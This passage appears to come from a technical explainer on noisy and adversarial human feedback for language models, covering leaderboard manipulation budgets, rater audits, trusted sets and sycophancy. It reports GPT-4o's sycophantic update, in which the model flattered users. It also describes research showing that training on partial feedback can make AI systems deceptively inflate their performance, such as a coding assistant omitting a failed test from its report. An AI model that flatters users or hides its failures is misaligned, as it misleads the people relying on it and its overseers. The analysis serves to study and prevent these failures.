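|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 57,477 | 2 |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 49,938 | 9 |
| WebDev Arena | Visitors | 10,501 | 18 |
| Search Arena | Visitors | 24,469 | 61 |
| MT-bench | Experts | 3,355 | 92 |

In both Chatbot Arena votes, one of the top two models lost to a far weaker one, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Such upsets have a large effect because the Bradley–Terry model gives them a low probability. GPT-5.1 considered both votes unusual, but unusual votes aren't necessarily wrong.

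Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that MT-bench may be more stable because it uses expert judges and carefully designed questions. It also has only six models, so the top ones may be less likely to be closely matched. The researchers found no consistent difference between human and AI judges.

In a follow-up, *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) added and reversed votes as well as deleting them. On the same number of Arena votes, changing the leader took five deletions, three reversals or nine additions. Making the lower model overtake the higher one by enough that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped took 13 times as many changes on average. Randomly chosen changes hardly affected the ranking, even at 30, the most they tried.

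A few random misclicks are therefore unlikely to affect a large leaderboard much, but filters don't delete votes at random. A filter that targets labels with low predicted probability will pick out upsets, where the lower-ranked model won, and these are also the votes most likely to change the order. If two models swap places after cleaning, it is usually safest to conclude that the data can't show which is better.

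*Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) calculates how many false votes a result is guaranteed to withstand. Suppose a gambler stakes 5% of their money on model A at even odds before every vote between A and B. If A isn't better, there is at most a 5% chance that the money ever grows twentyfold. A forged vote can multiply the money by at most 1.05. If A wins 5,500 of 10,000 votes, the money will still have grown more than twentyfold after the effect of 707 forged wins is removed. If the attacker can instead change real votes after seeing them, each change can turn a loss into a win, so the result is guaranteed to withstand only 345 changes.

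On 1.8 million Arena votes, the rankings of clearly separated models could withstand about 2,000 forged votes. But when the researchers tested all pairs at once, they couldn't certify that GPT-4o was better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The guarantee covers forged and altered votes, but not a bias that most honest voters share.

Developers should also check how the results change when they leave out whole raters, since one person's mistakes tend to go in the same direction. The Arena data used in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) doesn't identify voters, so this check is impossible there. Leaving out whole topics is easier. *DashArena* (2026), which ranks eight models on building data dashboards, dropped one topic at a time and found that at most two of the 28 model pairs changed order. Its votes come from an AI judge, so this stability doesn't show whether people would agree.

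### A worked audit

Suppose a project has 200 raters, and each of them answers 20 questions twice. The developer flags anyone who gives the same answer fewer than 15 times. Suppose also that 150 raters are careful and match themselves 86% of the time in the long run, 40 are careful but often undecided and match 75% of the time, and ten click at random. The developer doesn't know these numbers, but can use them to work out what the rule would do:

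| Raters | Number | Flagged | Flagged again after 20 more repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and steady | 150 | 8 | 0 |
| Careful but often undecided | 40 | 15 | 6 |
| Click at random | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 200 | 33 | 16 |

The rule catches nearly all the random clickers, but 23 of the 33 raters it flags are careful. False alarms outnumber correct flags because the pool has 19 careful raters for every clicker. If only two raters clicked at random, about 92% of those flagged would be careful.

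Removing all 33 raters would make the data less useful. Ten random clickers in 200 shrink the better answer's average lead to 95% of its true size, so the full dataset is worth about as much as labels from 180 careful raters (200 × 0.95²), while the removal would leave only 167. This comparison assumes that all careful raters are equally informative. Undecided raters probably contribute less than steady ones, but they would have to contribute much less to justify the removal.

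Repeating the test removes most of the careful raters from the list, but six of the 16 raters who fail twice are careful, because an undecided rater is likely to be undecided again. A better second test uses pairs with one clearly better answer. If careful raters give the same answer both times on 95% of those pairs, fewer than one in a thousand will fail, while random clickers will still nearly always fail. Raters who are careless only on difficult items will pass, so this test should be used only to find random clicking.

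Anyone who fails both tests should be able to appeal before losing work or pay. The developer should set the person's labels aside without deleting them, show the person some of the contradictory answers, and ask for an explanation. The rater may have misread the instructions, had a display problem, or changed their mind for a good reason. A reviewer can then review the explanation and new labels from that rater, mixed with labels from raters who passed, without knowing who was flagged or what the majority chose. If the appeal succeeds, the developer should restore the labels and any lost pay. The developer should also put a few raters who passed through the same review, because appeals can reveal false alarms but not careless raters whom the tests missed.

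## What the feedback alone cannot reveal

A reviewer who hears a rater's appeal adds a judgment that wasn't in the original data. Some questions about raters can't be answered without this kind of added information, however many labels the developer collects.

### The mirror image

Three raters who are right 90%, 90% and 80% of the time produce the same pattern of labels, and so the same agreement rates, as three who are right 10%, 10% and 20% of the time. The first three all choose the left-hand answer with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 65% when it is better, and the other three all choose it with the same probability when it is worse. As Karger and colleagues noted, this reversed explanation always fits equally well, so more labels wouldn't show which explanation is right.

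Only the assumption that most raters are better than chance rules out the reversed explanation, in which good raters are mistaken for bad ones and bad for good. The three-way formula builds in this assumption by taking the positive square root, and Dawid–Skene does so through its starting values. For RE-PO, Cao and colleagues require every starting reliability to lie between 0.5 and 1. They also start from models that other developers have already trained to follow instructions, and that earlier training helps determine which explanation the method reaches.

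The assumption is reasonable for most items because people can usually tell a good answer from gibberish. It is riskier for narrow classes of items, such as the robot-hand movements where people contradicted the true reward more than half the time.

Very little outside information is needed to tell which explanation of the feedback is right. *A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) gives an example in which the data fit only two solutions, one where every statement is true and one where every statement is false. Checking a single statement is enough to choose between them. If the person checking can make mistakes, a few more checks will do. Suppose a trusted person picks the better answer 80% of the time and judges nine items on which all three raters agree. Choosing the explanation that matches most of those judgments is right about 98% of the time.

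### Dishonest raters who copy the honest pattern

Assuming that raters are better than chance doesn't help against a more elaborate attack described in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016). Some raters are honest, and the others can do anything, including working together with full knowledge of how honest raters behave. If fewer than half of the raters are honest, the dishonest ones can copy the honest raters' whole pattern of judgments and apply it to the wrong items.

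Suppose 100 people compare answers from ten chatbots. Forty honest raters share a ranking of the chatbots and follow it 90% of the time. Forty imitators share a different ranking, made by shuffling the chatbots' names, and also follow it 90% of the time. The other 20 people click at random. The honest raters and the imitators contradict themselves equally often, and members of each group agree with each other equally often.

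A randomly shuffled ranking agrees with the original on about half of all pairs. The crowd's average accuracy is therefore 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 50% = 66% if the honest ranking is correct, and also 66% if the imitators' ranking is correct. The crowd is better than chance in both cases, and no algorithm can identify the 40 honest people from the labels.

Such exact imitation is unlikely in practice because the imitators would need to know how honest raters judge. But a large group can form a consistent cluster without planning to, for example if its members use the same chatbot or share tastes that differ from other raters'.

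### How a small trusted set picks the right group

Steinhardt and colleagues also show how to recover good items when most raters are dishonest. Honest raters roughly agree on which items are best, so they form one cluster containing a share α of the crowd. The crowd can contain at most 1/α separate clusters of that size. If α = 0.3, there are at most three, and the developer can choose among them using a *trusted set*, a small number of judgments that the developer makes or vouches for.

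Finding the clusters is the harder part. In a large project, two raters may have no items in common, so a direct comparison of their ratings is impossible. The algorithm therefore works with the whole table of raters and items:

1. Assign items to raters at random and collect a quality rating between 0 and 1 for each.
2. Mark the same number of top items for every rater, including items that the rater never saw. Choose the marks to fit the ratings as well as possible while keeping the number of different patterns in the table small.
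3. Have the developer rate a random sample of items, and score each rater's marks against those ratings.
4. Average the marks of the best-scoring share α of raters, and use these averages to select the final items.

Marking the same number of items for each rater limits spammers' influence. Otherwise, someone who gave half the items top marks could have more influence than an honest rater who praised only a tenth. The developer rates items only after everyone else has finished, so dishonest raters can't adapt to those ratings.

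Suppose there are n raters and n items, and the developer wants to find the best share β of the items. The theorem guarantees a selection whose average quality is at most ε below that of the true best items, with 99% probability, if the numbers of ratings are at least constant multiples of

each rater: 1 / (β × α³ × ε⁴)

the developer: log(1 / (αβε)) / (β × ε²)

Neither number depends on n. With an honest share of α = 0.3, β = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the developer rates about 2,600 items and each rater about 1.9 million. Halving the honest share to 15% multiplies each rater's number by eight but raises the developer's by only about 14%.

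The developer's number is close to the smallest possible, but the researchers think the raters' number can probably be reduced. They hope for a formula that would give about 600 in this example, again ignoring constants. The current theorem shows that recovery is possible but isn't a realistic plan for doing it.

Once the clusters are known, the developer needs relatively few trusted judgments to choose between them. Suppose the honest cluster's preferred answer matches the developer's choice on 85% of comparisons, and each of two imitating clusters matches it on 50%. With 30 trusted judgments, the honest cluster has a greater than 99% chance of matching the developer most often.

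The theorem assumes that honest raters make their errors independently. It also defines "reliable" as agreeing with the developer. When the developer thinks one item is clearly better than another, a reliable rater must think so too, at least on average. A rater who matches the developer's yes-or-no ratings only 60% of the time, or who is much stricter than the developer, still qualifies, but a careful rater who wants different things from the developer does not count as reliable.

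### Learning from mostly untrusted data

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) extends this approach to many kinds of estimation. If only half the data are real, the other half can be a copy with its average shifted, and nothing in the data shows which average is right. The paper's method therefore computes a short list of possible answers, at least one of which is close to the truth, and uses trusted data to choose from it. Choosing among m answers takes a number of trusted data points roughly proportional to log m.

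This works because bad data that resemble the good data shift the result only slightly, while bad data that are very different form a detectable separate cluster. When the share of good data, α, is at most half, the error bound for an average grows roughly in proportion to 1/√α, so reducing α from 30% to 7.5% roughly doubles the bound.

A trusted set used only to choose an answer from the list can't make the listed answers more accurate. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms produced inaccurate lists, so the answers chosen from them were inaccurate too.

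Surprisingly few honest raters can be enough if there are many raters in total. In Meister and Valiant's model, each rater answers r randomly chosen yes-or-no questions, and honest raters get each one wrong with probability p. Recovering nearly all the answers with a small trusted set is possible if

α > 1 / (2 − 2p)^r

If honest raters are wrong one time in ten (p = 10%) and make up 30% of all raters (α = 30%), three questions per rater are enough. With ten questions each and the same error rate, the honest share can be as low as 0.3%. At the threshold, the other raters can make every possible pattern of answers equally common, so the data contain no information. However, the method needs about n^r raters for n questions and r answers per rater. For 1,000 questions and three answers per rater, that is about a billion people.

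The same result shows that the method's estimates depend on who supplies the trusted set. Meister and Valiant imagine a company with a large survey of product preferences that doesn't record who is a student. If the company hires some students to judge a few random products, it can use the survey to estimate students' preferences for nearly all the others. If it hired retired people instead, it could estimate their preferences from the same survey. For the raters who split 70–30 between cautious and direct answers, the choice of trusted set could likewise determine which group the method treats as reliable.

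A developer can also save trusted judgments for the items that need them most. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) uses the size of the majority to identify these items. If 30% of raters are reliable and each errs 10% of the time, at most 70% + 3% = 73% of the labels on an item should be wrong. In a large enough group, an answer that more than 73% choose must be right. This again assumes that reliable raters don't all make the same mistake.

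### When most raters share a bias

If most raters prefer longer or more flattering answers, those raters pass the consistency and agreement checks. Grouping raters into clusters doesn't help either, because the largest cluster is biased and its members may all be sincere.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*. The model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

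Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated tests of the model's behavior also generally looked good. Some expert testers thought the behavior felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It finished the release on a Friday, knew by Sunday that something was wrong, and began fully reverting to the previous version on Monday.

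Users supplied the judgments in both the thumbs-up data and the user test, so a good test result couldn't rule out a bias in the training signal. However, the episode doesn't show the effect of thumbs-up data alone, because OpenAI changed several things at once. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

More recent measurements suggest that people's preference for agreement is real but uneven. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had an AI model grade how strongly answers in three preference datasets agreed with the user. They subtracted the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was less agreeable from the share in which it was more agreeable:

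| Type of claim by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is therefore appropriate, since answers should agree with valid claims. The results also contradict the idea that raters everywhere reward flattery. But Arena voters favored agreement most strongly on moral claims that the grader labeled invalid. The grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 test examples, so its errors probably don't explain a 23-point gap.

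Even a modest shared bias can grow during training. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze a standard setup in which training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(β × reward), then rescales the results to add up to 1. The number β sets how strongly training favors answers with high rewards.

Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time before training, and 60% of raters prefer agreement to correction. The Bradley–Terry reward gap is then ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. After training, the model agrees 39% of the time with β = 1 and 76% of the time with β = 5.

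A few strong preferences can reverse this effect, because rewards depend on the average log-odds, not on how often most raters prefer agreement. If 60% of raters prefer agreement on each of nine pairs, but only 1% do on a tenth pair, the average log-odds favor correction.

Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions that included the user's wrong guess. For each prompt, they compared 64 answers that endorsed the mistake with 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the endorsements scored higher on average. When they generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy became more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. This result supports the account of how training amplifies a bias, but it doesn't show how much of the bias came from human raters.

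One conjecture is that people who label answers to their own prompts add to the problem, because they may share the misconception in the prompt. The large Arena gap fits this. But raters in Community Alignment also wrote some of their own prompts, and they slightly preferred answers that didn't endorse invalid moral claims.

Style is even harder to interpret because a longer or better organized answer may be better. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed more than 127,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government-backed site similar to Arena. After they adjusted for which model wrote each answer and for other features of style, a one-standard-deviation increase raised the odds of winning by 11% for bold text, 8% for length and 17% for variety of vocabulary. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but comparisons with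 outside benchmarks didn't show that the adjusted ranking measured ability any better.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) found that people chose the higher-quality answer more often than chance, and that length was associated with about 66% of that advantage. But the better answers also tended to be longer, so the figure doesn't measure how much of people's preference was a mistake.

Shared working conditions might also bias raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress could change which answers people reward. If stress affected a whole team in the same way, neither averaging nor agreement checks would remove the effect. This is a hypothesis, and most public evidence of strain comes from content moderators, not people who compare chatbot answers.

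### Errors that raters can't see

Raters may all miss the same mistake because they lack the knowledge to spot it. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had three raters choose between two similar answers, one of which contained one to three planted factual errors. On average, they chose the answer without the planted errors about 77% of the time. Adding raters helps if each one misses different errors, but not if they all lack the same knowledge.

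*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that factual errors had relatively little weight in people's overall scores. Asking raters to judge accuracy separately may not solve this problem. In the same study, raters who were shown answers to a different prompt marked them down for factual errors, although answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false.

When raters cannot see a model's errors, training on their feedback can also reward the model for hiding them. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study raters who see only part of what an AI system did. They prove that, under certain conditions, training on such feedback is guaranteed to produce a system that deceptively inflates its performance, does things mainly to impress the rater, or both. For example, a rater who sees only a coding assistant's report may prefer one that leaves out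 a failed test. Other raters who see the same report will probably prefer it too.

### What outside information costs

Each source of outside information can resolve some of these problems, but it also gives someone's judgment more influence over the result:

| Source | What it can settle | Main cost | Whose judgment it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted judgments | Which explanation or group to believe, and whether a suspected bias exists | Careful work by people the developer trusts | The developer's, or that of the people the developer chooses |
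| Expert fact checks | Whether an answer is true | Expert time for each claim | The experts' and their sources' |
| Later outcomes | Whether an answer helped in the end | Waiting and tracking what users do | That of whoever chooses the outcome |
| A model of where people err | How much weight to give labels on items people often misjudge | Research on raters' knowledge and mistakes | That of whoever builds the model |

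Testing for a shared bias takes more trusted judgments than resolving the mirror image or choosing between three clusters. If the crowd prefers the longer answer in 65% of pairs and a trusted person would prefer it in 55%, reliably detecting the difference takes about 200 trusted judgments. The developer also has to suspect a length bias before testing for it, because low overall agreement between the crowd and the trusted person wouldn't show why they differ.

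If the trusted person shares the crowd's bias, the check won't detect it. Experts aren't neutral either, since in MultiPref they often disagreed with the crowd and with one another. Jha recommends that anyone who reports how well an AI judge agrees with people also say which group supplied the labels. It makes sense to say who labeled a trusted set, too.

Fact checks depend less on taste, but they cover only part of what people ask. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined 50 conversations and found factual claims in 12 responses. Nine of the 12 contained at least one error, and in two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. Checking against reputable sources didn't always help, because some of them repeated the same dubious statistics.

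Later outcomes can reveal problems that people don't notice when they first read an answer. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Besides collecting an immediate rating, a developer could check whether suggested code still works a week later. But the choice of outcome matters, because rewarding a chatbot whenever users return could also encourage flattery.

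Modeling raters' mistakes can make existing labels more useful without requiring someone to check every item. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how closely a rater's feedback is expected to match what they really value. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted model gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did.

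To see how such an adjustment can work, suppose 58% of raters choose an accurate answer over one with a subtle error. If a share q notices the error and the others choose at random, then the share s of those who notice and prefer the accurate answer is

s = (0.58 − 0.5 × (1 − q)) / q

If 20% of raters notice the error, s is 90%, but if 40% notice it, s is only 70%. The same labels fit any s from 58%, if everyone notices the error, to 100%, if only 16% do. The developer therefore has to estimate q, the share who notice, in some other way, for example by planting errors and asking raters whether they saw them. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* analyzes when such ambiguity remains even with a model of what raters believe, and proposes a way to rely less on getting that model exactly right.
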